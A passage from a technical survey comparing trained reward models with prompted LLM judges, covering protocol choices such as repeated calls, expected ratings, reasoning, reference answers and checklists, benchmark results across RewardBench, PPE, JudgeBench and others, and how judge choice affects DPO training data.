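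Averaging can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. If the judge misses the same mistake in a proof on all eight calls, the average score will be wrong too.

### Lail and Markham's experiment

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how much such changes help. They used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. The judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude models with reasoning switched off, rated each response separately using the benchmark's own prompt, which still asked for a short explanation. A judge got an item right only if it rated the correct response above all the others, so a tie for first place counted as an error.

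The two main changes tried were adding a sentence to the prompt with a criterion for the item's category, and averaging eight ratings for each response. For maths items, for example, the judge was told to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate.

| Judge | Calls per response | Added criterion | Accuracy | Ties | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
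| GPT-5.4 | 1 | no | 71.7% | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | yes | 74.7% | 17.4% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | no | 81.5% | 4.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | yes | 83.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | no | 72.3% | – | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | yes | 83.4% | – | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | yes | 81.5% | – | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | no | 84.8% | – | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | yes | 85.8% | – | 1.3 |
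| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | no | 71.4% | – | 0.4 |

Eight calls cost about five times as much as one because a developer who requests several outputs at once pays for the input only once. Most of the benefit comes from the first few calls, and GPT-5.4 already reached 78.4% with three.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, achieved the best result, at about a quarter of the cost of GPT-5.4 with the same protocol. Lail and Markham report this as a gain of 13.5 points over a baseline of 72.3%, which is Claude Sonnet 4.6's score. The gain over GPT-5.4's baseline is 14.1 points. Both gains reflect a change of model as well as a change of protocol. For GPT-5.4 alone, the two protocol changes together added 11.9 points.

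The added criterion had mixed effects on maths items. With one call, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 61.2% to 73.2%, but with eight calls, it lowered Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 89.0% to 75.3%. Sonnet's overall score barely changed because the criteria helped in other categories. Lail and Markham fixed the wording before they collected any data, so they could not have chosen it to fit the results, but they tested only one wording per category. They also knew each item's category in advance, whereas a developer with unsorted user requests would have to identify the category first.

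The gain from averaging depends heavily on how ties are treated. With one call, GPT-5.4 got 28.3% of items wrong, but this includes ties, which made up 20.4% of items. It chose a wrong response on only about 8%. With eight calls, it tied on 4.5% of items and chose a wrong response on 14%. Averaging therefore settled most of the ties, some of them incorrectly. A developer who broke ties at random would gain less from averaging. If every tie were between the correct response and one other, breaking ties at random would raise the one-call score to about 82% and the eight-call score to about 84%.

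Two other ideas helped little. Showing the judge an example with a rating, to anchor its scale, added one or two points with one call and almost nothing with eight. Sending uncertain items from a small model to a larger one was no better than making eight calls to the small model.

Both authors work at Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in how well such judges work. They have published their code. They collected data only once, on one benchmark, and didn't test whether the gains persist when the judge reasons first.

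### Using the whole distribution

Repeated calls are a way of estimating the probabilities that the model assigns to each rating. If the developer can read those probabilities directly, one call is enough. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of an 8, 30% of a 9 and 10% of a 7. Its expected rating is

0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.2

If the chances of a 9 and a 7 are swapped for response B, its expected rating is 7.8. The most likely rating is 8 for both responses, so a program that reads only the text rates them equally.

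Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the expected rating with the most likely one across four models, several protocols and two benchmarks. The expected rating was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. For pointwise ratings without an explanation on RewardBench, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Each tie counted as half a point, so these gains don't depend on treating ties as errors.

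Ties explain most of the difference in accuracy between using GPT-4o's most likely rating and using its expected rating. The most likely ratings of the two responses were tied on 17% of items, and on those items the better response had the higher expected rating 72% of the time. On the other items, the two methods were about equally accurate.

The models in that experiment are old, but Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the distribution usually works better than taking the single score. No score range, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, was reliably best across their judges and datasets. Their method combines the distributions of several judges and gives each judge a different weight for each example. Compared with the best single judge, it improved the correlation with the reference ratings in 12 of 16 tests, by 0.04 on average.

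Randomness in sampling helps for the same reason. If a judge scored both responses 8 on every call, more calls would never separate them. Lail and Markham varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points at a temperature of 1, but by only 4.6 points at 0, where outputs vary much less.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many current models can generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can switch this on or off. Jayarao and colleagues tested whether this reasoning helps with judging by having small Qwen3 models compare pairs of responses from RewardBench in both orders. They also tried giving the non-reasoning model various kinds of help. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model follow, with the average taken over the four categories.

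| Protocol | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven solved examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
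| Reasoning switched on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning added 10.5 points for less than twice the compute. Combining several verdicts added only 0.9 points, far less than averaging added in Lail and Markham's experiment, probably because this prompt required a choice between two responses, which leaves few ties for extra calls to break.

Reasoning helped most when the judge had to check something. On ordinary chat, the model was right with or without reasoning on 93% of items. On safety, however, a written rubric did better than reasoning. The rubric described a good refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests, and a model can't work out a developer's policy on such matters by thinking longer.

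In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most on maths and coding questions, and helped little or even hurt on safety and knowledge questions. In some failures, the judge's reasoning included considerations irrelevant to the request.

Larger and newer models still benefit from reasoning. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench and from 82.7% to 87.8% on a sample of RewardBench 2. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, reasoning added less than two points. The biggest gain came when GPT-5.6 had to choose one of 16 responses to questions with a single correct answer. It chose a correct response 74.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.2% with it.

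Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking a judge to write a short explanation before its rating often made the rating less accurate, because once the model has written that a response is good, it puts nearly all the probability on one number. When they used expected ratings, judges without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 cases. Small models choosing directly between two responses, however, usually did better with an explanation. None of these judges had the long reasoning mode of current models, so the result applies only to brief explanations.

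The model can also give its explanation after the verdict, in which case the explanation can't affect the verdict because the model generates text in order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They suggest that when a weak judge explains first, a mistaken explanation can lead it to a mistaken verdict.

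### Reference answers

A reference answer is a solution that the developer puts in the judge's prompt. The judge then only has to check whether a response agrees with the solution, instead of solving the problem itself. The developer can use the same reference answer for any number of responses to the same request.

Subramanian tested how short references affect the accuracy of decision models, which answer yes/no and multiple-choice questions with a probability and generate no text. GPT-5.6 wrote a reference for each request. With these references, 11 of 14 decision models scored between 90% and 93% on JudgeBench, about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Without them, the best decision model scored 84.6%.

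References work poorly when a request has many good answers. On RewardBench 2, which has many such requests, 11 of the 14 models did better with a checklist than with a reference. An error in the reference also affects the verdict on every response.

### Checklists

*AutoChecklist* (2026) defines a checklist as a set of yes/no questions for assessing a text. The developer has a language model write questions for the particular request, and the judge then answers them for each response instead of giving an overall rating. In a prompt reproduced in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the model is told to write two to eight precise questions, worded so that "yes" always means the response succeeded. Another way to write the questions is to generate good and bad responses first and have a model identify what separates them.

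The answers then have to become a score. Zhang, Li and colleagues use a weighted share:

score = total weight of the questions answered "yes" / total of all positive weights

The formula also allows questions about faults, which have negative weights. An invented checklist for the user whose presentation went badly might look like this:

| Question | Weight | Sympathetic response | Clinical response |
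|---|---|---|---|
| Does it acknowledge the user's distress? | 5 | yes | no |
| Does it suggest a practical step? | 3 | yes | yes |
| Does it leave the analysis for later? | 2 | yes | no |
| Does it lecture the user? | −4 | no | yes |

The sympathetic response scores 10/10 = 1, and the clinical one scores (3 − 4)/10 = −0.1. The weights work like those from ArmoRM's gating network, but here both the questions and the weights can be specific to one request.

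The judge can answer all the questions in one call or use a separate call for each. Separate calls cost more, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), following earlier work, recommends them because of the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion improves the verdicts on others. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made their smaller judge answer "yes" more often, especially to criteria early in the list.

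A short checklist can produce only a few different scores, so ties return. In the same experiments, replacing yes/no answers with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings but did not consistently make the judgements more accurate.

Checklists seem to help weak judges more than strong ones. Subramanian gave the decision models six general questions and three to six that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for each request. On RewardBench 2, this raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 11 to 14 points. Of the five strongest models, only one gained significantly, and only on one benchmark. Kev-4B, the model examined in most detail, scored 70.3% on RewardBench 2 with the specific questions and 60.3% with the general ones.

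### Comparing a reward model with "the prompted judge"

A reward model such as ArmoRM gives a response the same score each time, but the benchmark result of a prompted model such as GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 depends on the protocol used. Without any reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored anywhere from 71.7% to 83.6% on the same RewardBench 2 items, depending on the protocol. On the task of choosing from 16 responses, switching on reasoning changed GPT-5.6's score by almost 17 points.

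This difference is large enough to change which judge scores higher. A reward model that scored 78% on Lail and Markham's items would beat GPT-5.4 by about six points if the researchers used the standard prompt and one call, but would lose by about the same margin if they added a one-sentence criterion and averaged eight calls.

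## Which kind picks the better response more often?

Neither kind has led for long. ArmoRM beat prompted GPT-4 judges on the main benchmark of 2024, but prompted models from the same year beat it on most later benchmarks. In 2025 a much stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, matched a panel of prompted models. The best prompted models of 2026 are ahead again when the judge has to work out the right answer, but the evidence is mixed on matters of taste.

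### The 2024 result

RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs of responses, and guessing scores 50%. Wang and colleagues compared ArmoRM with two prompted judges.

| | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 72.6 |

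ArmoRM led in every category, but about half of its overall lead over GPT-4 Turbo came from Reasoning, which consists of maths solutions and computer code. Tan and colleagues suspect that high Reasoning scores reflect leaked test data, because many developers trained their reward models on PRM800K, the collection of step-by-step solutions from which the maths items were drawn. ArmoRM's gate was trained partly on 80,000 pairs from PRM800K, so some of its lead may come from that training.

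ArmoRM scores higher on the same benchmark in later tables, such as the one in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which lists it at 90.4. Newer averages leave out Prior Sets, and without it ArmoRM scores (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3) / 4 = 90.8. A revised safety score about 1.6 points lower would explain the remaining 0.4-point difference. GPT-4o scores 86.7 in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* table, so ArmoRM's lead over it shrinks from 5.7 points to 3.7.

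### The same judges on newer benchmarks

Several teams have since built harder tests. PPE, from Frick and colleagues, has two parts. PPE Preference uses their Chatbot Arena votes, and PPE Correctness pairs right and wrong answers to questions that a program can check. RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday task, and its labels began as GPT-4 ratings, which people then verified. RM-Bench pairs responses that are nearly identical except for an error in one, and varies their style separately. The table shows how ArmoRM, its backbone and two prompted models from 2024 did on all of these.

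| Benchmark | FsfairX (ArmoRM's backbone) | ArmoRM | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 90.4 | 86.7 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 66.5 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| PPE Preference | 63.1 | 60.6 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 61.1 | 60.6 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| RMB | 70.2 | 64.6 | 73.8 | 70.6 |
| RM-Bench | 70.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBench | 59.9 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
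| Average | 67.5 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 70.8 |

ArmoRM beat the prompted models only on RewardBench and, narrowly, on its successor. It trailed GPT-4o on every other benchmark, by a tenth of a point on JudgeBench and by nine points on RMB.

ArmoRM and its backbone, FsfairX, have practically the same average score across the seven benchmarks. Adding the 19 ratings and the gate raised the score by 5.7 points on RewardBench and 3.6 on RewardBench 2, but lowered it on the other five, in some cases only slightly. Most of the improvement that Wang and colleagues reported was therefore specific to the RewardBench family of tests.

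Other reward models showed the same pattern as ArmoRM. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench often did no better elsewhere than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

On PPE Correctness, whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat ArmoRM depended on the prompt. ArmoRM scored 61%. Frick and colleagues measured 68% for Claude with the prompt from Arena-Hard, which has the judge write its own answer before comparing the responses, and 59% with the prompt from AlpacaEval, an older test.

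### RewardBench 2 and its six domains

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder to prepare for. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real users' previously unreleased conversations. Most items have one right response among four, so guessing scores 25% on them.

Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The format alone could produce much of that drop. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the right response above all three others 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

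A reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, built on Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2 below), scored highest in the comparison by Malik and colleagues. The table compares it with two prompted models from 2025. Malik and colleagues had each prompted model rate responses separately and also choose among all four, then reported the better result.

| Domain | Items | What the right response does | Skywork-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
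|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 183 | reaches the correct answer | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 450 | refuses or complies as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 495 | answers the question the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
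| Ties | 102 | gives any one of several valid answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

ArmoRM scored 66.5, almost 18 points below Skywork-V2, a model of the same size released a year later. Skywork-V2 led Claude Opus 4 by the most in precise instruction following (24 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro by the most in Focus (18 points). To make the wrong responses in Focus, Malik and colleagues had a language model alter the prompt slightly and collected answers to the altered version, which read well but miss what the user wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 12 points better than Skywork-V2 at maths.

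Newer prompted models have probably overtaken it. Compared with its 84.1%, Lai and colleagues report 92% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Subramanian reports 87.8% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning on a sample of the items. These researchers used different protocols, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

### A like-for-like calculation

An average over domains gives the 102 Ties items as much weight as the 495 Focus items. Lail and Markham instead counted every item equally, and their best prompted judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight ratings per response and an added criterion, got 85.8% right. Comparing Skywork-V2 with that figure requires weighting each of its domain scores by the number of items in the domain.

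Lail and Markham's 1,753 items each had one correct response and three worse ones. That description rules out Ties and fits the other five domains, which have 1,763 items in all. Weighting Skywork-V2's scores by the number of items gives

(475 × 84.6 + 160 × 66.3 + 183 × 77.6 + 450 × 96.7 + 495 × 98.4) / 1,763 = 89.2

The reward model leads by 3.4 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Safety and Focus, Skywork-V2's two best domains, supply 54% of the items. Skywork-V2 would score 84.7 if the five domains had equal weights, and nobody has published the domain scores needed to reweight the Haiku result. Lail and Markham also counted ties as errors, which penalizes a judge that gives whole-number ratings more than one that outputs decimals. Averaging eight ratings removes most ties, so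 ties could explain only part of the gap.

The weighting can reverse the ranking of two models. The same calculation gives 80.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.9 for Claude Opus 4, although Gemini leads by three points in the published average.

The prompted judges in Lail and Markham's experiment also had reasoning switched off. The calculation therefore supports only the conclusion that a good 8-billion-parameter reward model was more accurate on this benchmark than a carefully prompted small model that did not reason first.

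### A reward model against the models that labelled its data

Skywork-V2 is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that gives each response a single score, without any of ArmoRM's extra components. Liu and colleagues focused on the training data, starting with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote and labelled most of these pairs.

In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Prompted models then labelled many more pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples, and several models voted on each label.

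Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, tested it on the human-labelled pairs, and used the results to choose what to label next. If the model gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they looked for eight similar unlabelled pairs. If p was higher, they looked for 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair the model got right with 90% confidence led to only one new pair. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

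The second stage needed no new human labels. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used it to screen the millions of remaining pairs. They kept a pair's original label if it matched this model's choice and also the choice of either the prompted models or the best reward model from the first stage. About 26 million pairs remained at the end.

In a rerun of the first stage without human guidance, the reward model's average benchmark score levelled off at 74 to 75, compared with 83 for the full method. Prompted models supplied most of the new labels in both cases, but their labels were much less useful without human examples.

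Liu and colleagues then tested whether the prompted models could judge responses themselves. They combined all the models that had labelled data during the project into one judge, and each model voted multiple times.

| Benchmark | Skywork-V2 | Experimental version | Prompted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
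| RMB | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | 85.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

The main reward model ties with an ensemble that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which is remarkable for a single model with 8 billion parameters. The headline comparison of 88.6 to 86.0 in favour of the reward model uses an experimental version, which also learned from pairs discarded in screening, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped.

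Good training data does not guarantee this accuracy. A version trained on the same 26 million pairs but built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3 and scored 82.6 on RM-Bench, ten points below the Llama version. The developers of Rufus-Air chose the Qwen version as their judge, so a policy described as trained with "Skywork-Reward-V2" may have had a noticeably weaker judge than the best published scores suggest.

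### When the judge has to work out the answer

The ensemble's two wins are on the benchmarks with the hardest exam, maths and coding questions. This fits a common view that trained reward models are better at judging subjective preference and prompted reasoning models are better at judging checkable correctness. The evidence supports the part about correctness fairly well, with one qualification.

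The five reward models from 2024 that Tan and colleagues tested on JudgeBench scored between 59% and 64%. Among prompted models without long reasoning, GPT-4o scored 57% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 71% at low reasoning effort, 77% at medium and 81% at high.

The scoring rules favour reward models. A prompted judge sees each pair of responses in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors, so it would score 25% by guessing independently each time, while a reward model would score 50% by guessing. Tan and colleagues report 41% for a prompted Llama-3.1-8B and 62% for a Skywork reward model built on it, and some of that 21-point gap comes from the difference in scoring. The reasoning models' lead is more convincing because they were scored under the stricter rule.

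The scores also depend on how researchers average the four subjects. Liu and colleagues give each subject equal weight, which puts o3-mini at 86.2 and Skywork-V2 at 80.0. Weighting all 350 pairs equally gives 80.9 and 78.6. The gap shrinks from six points to two because coding, where o3-mini made no mistakes, has only 42 pairs. Newer prompted models have a clearer lead. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1% in Subramanian's tests, and *Reliability without Validity* reports 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

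The subject scores show where reasoning helps.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Skywork-V2 | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's accuracy by 20 points on logic puzzles and similar problems, but by less than five on knowledge questions from university-level exams. Longer reasoning can help a judge solve a puzzle but does little if the judge never learned the relevant fact. Skywork-V2 was nine points more accurate than o3-mini on the knowledge questions, although their answers are just as checkable as the others.

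RM-Bench supports the same conclusion. Its wrong responses contain definite errors, sometimes a single changed word, yet Skywork-V2 beat the ensemble by almost four points. Prompted models therefore seem to have an advantage when the judge must derive the answer, not whenever a question has a right answer.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether judging is easier than solving by comparing models' accuracy at answering the JudgeBench questions with their accuracy as judges. GPT-4o solved 55% of the problems and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly. Overall, the models judged about as well as they solved, but results varied considerably by subject. GPT-4o solved 74% of the coding problems but judged only 60% of the coding pairs correctly, while in maths it solved 59% and judged 75% correctly. If judging ability follows solving ability,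 each new generation of reasoning models should judge difficult answers better, even without training for the task.

### Human preference

The best prompted language models slightly outperformed the best reward model on subjective preference in 2024, contrary to the other part of the common view. On the Arena votes collected by Frick and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the voter 67.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, while the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%. ArmoRM reached 60.6%, less than a point above a rule that always picks the longer response. GPT-4o led ArmoRM by 13 points on maths prompts, where voters presumably cared about the right answer, compared with 7 points overall.

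Skywork-V2 reversed this order, scoring 77.3% to the ensemble's 75.7%. The gap is small, and much of a reward model's success in predicting these votes may depend on training on votes from similar people. When Liu and colleagues trained separate reward models on dozens of public datasets, the one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes was the best at predicting PPE's votes, at 69.4%, but its average over all seven benchmarks was only 61.7, among the lowest.

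A prompted judge can also learn from examples if a developer puts them in its prompt. Liu and colleagues compared several labelling methods against the human labels from their own project.

| Who labels | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Prompted models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |
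| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

Without human help, the prompted models were much weaker on subjective pairs. With curation and examples, they agreed with the project's labels more often than unaided people did. The same annotators supplied both the examples and the labels, so the result shows that prompted models can learn one group's standards, but it may overstate how well they would predict other people's.

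Recent single models do not show a clear advantage for either kind. Lai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 63% on Arena votes, lower than GPT-4o in 2024 and far below the ensemble. Gemini 3 Pro is much stronger than GPT-4o in other respects, so it is probably not worse at recognising what people like. Differences in the prompts and in the treatment of ties may explain its lower score, and their effect could easily be larger than the 1.6 points that separate Skywork-V2 from the ensemble.

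### Unfamiliar languages and subjects

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, used Korean to test whether trained judges do badly on material unlike their training data. They wrote 90 instructions about Korean culture and collected answers from 31 language models. People rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers formed 818 pairs, each with one answer rated above 3 and one rated 2 or lower.

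The reward model FsfairX, trained on English data, picked the better Korean answer 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 87.8% for GPT-4o. The change of language had no visible effect on its accuracy, although the answers in each pair differed widely in quality, which makes the better one fairly easy to pick. Three other reward models scored higher than FsfairX on RewardBench but lower in Korean, and the one with the highest RewardBench score, 93.8, had the lowest Korean score, 81.1. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but ArmoRM and its backbone show the same pattern on the newer English benchmarks.

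False information caused more trouble. Son and colleagues inserted errors into 54 good answers and paired each with the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original in 37 cases, GPT-4o in 36, and FsfairX in only 21. With so few pairs, 21 is not reliably different from the 27 expected by guessing, but it suggests that FsfairX could not detect the errors at all.

Son and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on 99 graduate-level science questions. They had GPT-4o generate 32 solutions to each question and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. Large prompted models scored between 30% and 65%, depending on the model and the language, while the four reward models scored between 9% and 34%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so scores this low are not explained by the reward models being too small for such hard questions, as Son and colleagues suggest. A judge that is wrong on 90%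 of pairs must be responding to something that the wrong answers have in common.

The way the pairs were selected may explain this. Son and colleagues kept any question with at least one correct solution among the 32. On a very hard question, GPT-4o's usual answer is wrong, and a correct one may be a rare accident reached through poor reasoning. A judge that prefers the more typical and fluent solution will then choose the wrong one. Frick and colleagues used questions from the same source but generally dropped those with fewer than 10% correct responses. Two Skywork reward models that scored between 9% and 18% in the Korean project scored 53% and 57% on these pairs.

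In a specialised field, a current prompted model picks the better response more often. On Huang and colleagues' legal questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was almost nine points more accurate than the best reward model. Law requires both detailed knowledge and step-by-step argument, and a large reasoning model may do well there because of its strength in either or both.

### What accuracy scores can hide

Overlap between training data and test items is hard to rule out, especially for judges trained on millions of public pairs. Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and responses for shared runs as short as five words, then had a language model separate real overlaps from common phrases, and it found no real overlaps. Such checks catch copied text but can miss a reworded question. The problem also affects prompted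 models, whose developers rarely disclose what they trained on.

Language models produced many of the labels that these benchmarks count as correct. For the Factuality items in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models check each response, kept it only if the models agreed, and spot-checked the results by hand. This removes many doubtful items, but an error that both models miss enters the answer key, and a judge that notices it loses a point. The labels in RMB started from GPT-4's ratings, and GPT-4o's lead over ArmoRM is largest on that benchmark. RMB's results cannot show whether the lead is related to the source of the labels.

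A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. GPT-4o generated JudgeBench's pairs, so the benchmark consists of questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets wrong. Tan and colleagues made a second set of pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was more accurate than GPT-4o on the original pairs (64% to 57%) but less accurate on the pairs it wrote (45% to 54%).

Accuracy also doesn't measure margins. A judge gets full credit for scoring the right response a hundredth of a point higher, and ArmoRM's scores often differ by only a few hundredths. The Ties domain in RewardBench 2 is an exception, because its score drops when the gap between valid answers is larger than the gap between valid and invalid ones. Suppose the user asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a judge gives "red" a score of 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. The judge is accurate because both valid answers beat the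 wrong one, but it separates red from green by 2.0 and green from brown by only 0.5. In reinforcement learning, a model trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red than by switching from brown to green.

Small reward models do badly on Ties. The smallest in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 34.0 in Ties, compared with 79.4 in Focus. Skywork-V2 scored 81.2 in Ties, slightly less than Claude Opus 4. Two versions of LMUnit, a trained judge that checks responses against written criteria, scored highest, with about 90 each.

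Two judges with similar accuracy can make very different kinds of mistakes. Frick and colleagues used each judge's verdicts to rank the 20 language models in their data and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. ArmoRM and the rule that picks the longer response agreed with individual voters about equally often, 60.6% and 59.8% of the time. But ArmoRM's ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking, while the length rule's had a correlation of 0.34. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters was the least accurate judge, at 56.6%, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.95. Errors spread evenly over the models cancel out across thousands of comparisons, but a rule that always picks the longer response keeps favouring the same wordy models.

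## Which kind labels better training data?

In the most direct test, a policy trained on ArmoRM's labels did better on most measures than one trained on labels from a plainly prompted model with 72 billion parameters. But when the same model had a checklist for each request, the policy trained on its labels did better than ArmoRM's on four of the five benchmarks. In comparisons from 2026, trained generative judges produced the best labels. Most of these results relied on a GPT-4 model to grade the trained policies, which favours any judge with preferences similar to that model's.

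### From scores to a trained policy

The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the judge scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair. The developer trains the policy on these pairs with DPO or a similar method and tests the result. To compare judges, researchers repeat the procedure with the same prompts and starting model, changing only the judge.

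The number of responses sampled per prompt varies. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) used five, and *Thinking LLMs* (2024) used eight. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used two, but kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest differences in score.

Nearly all of this work uses two tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval has 805 requests, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the policy's response to each is better than its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long responses. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical requests and the same grader, but it compares the policy's responses with those of an older GPT-4.

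### Why the chosen response matters most

When a judge labels training data, picking the best response accurately matters more than picking the worst. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a Skywork reward model's scores to sort the responses to each prompt into five tiers. When the rejected response always came from the worst tier, moving the chosen response from the second-worst tier to the best raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response always came from the best tier, moving the rejected response from the second-best tier to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each change raised the score by little more than a point.

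The same paper derives a formula for the policy that DPO would reach if training minimised its loss completely:

new probability ∝ old probability × (p_chosen / p_rejected)^(1/β)

Here p_chosen is how often a response appears as the chosen one, and p_rejected is how often it appears as the rejected one. β controls how closely DPO keeps the policy to the original model, and is unrelated to the β in ArmoRM's training. If β is 1 and the rejected responses are ordinary samples from the original model, p_rejected cancels out the original model's probability, and the new policy writes responses exactly as good as the chosen ones. For example, if 20% of the original model's responses are good but 50% of the judge's chosen responses are, the trained policy gives good responses half the time.

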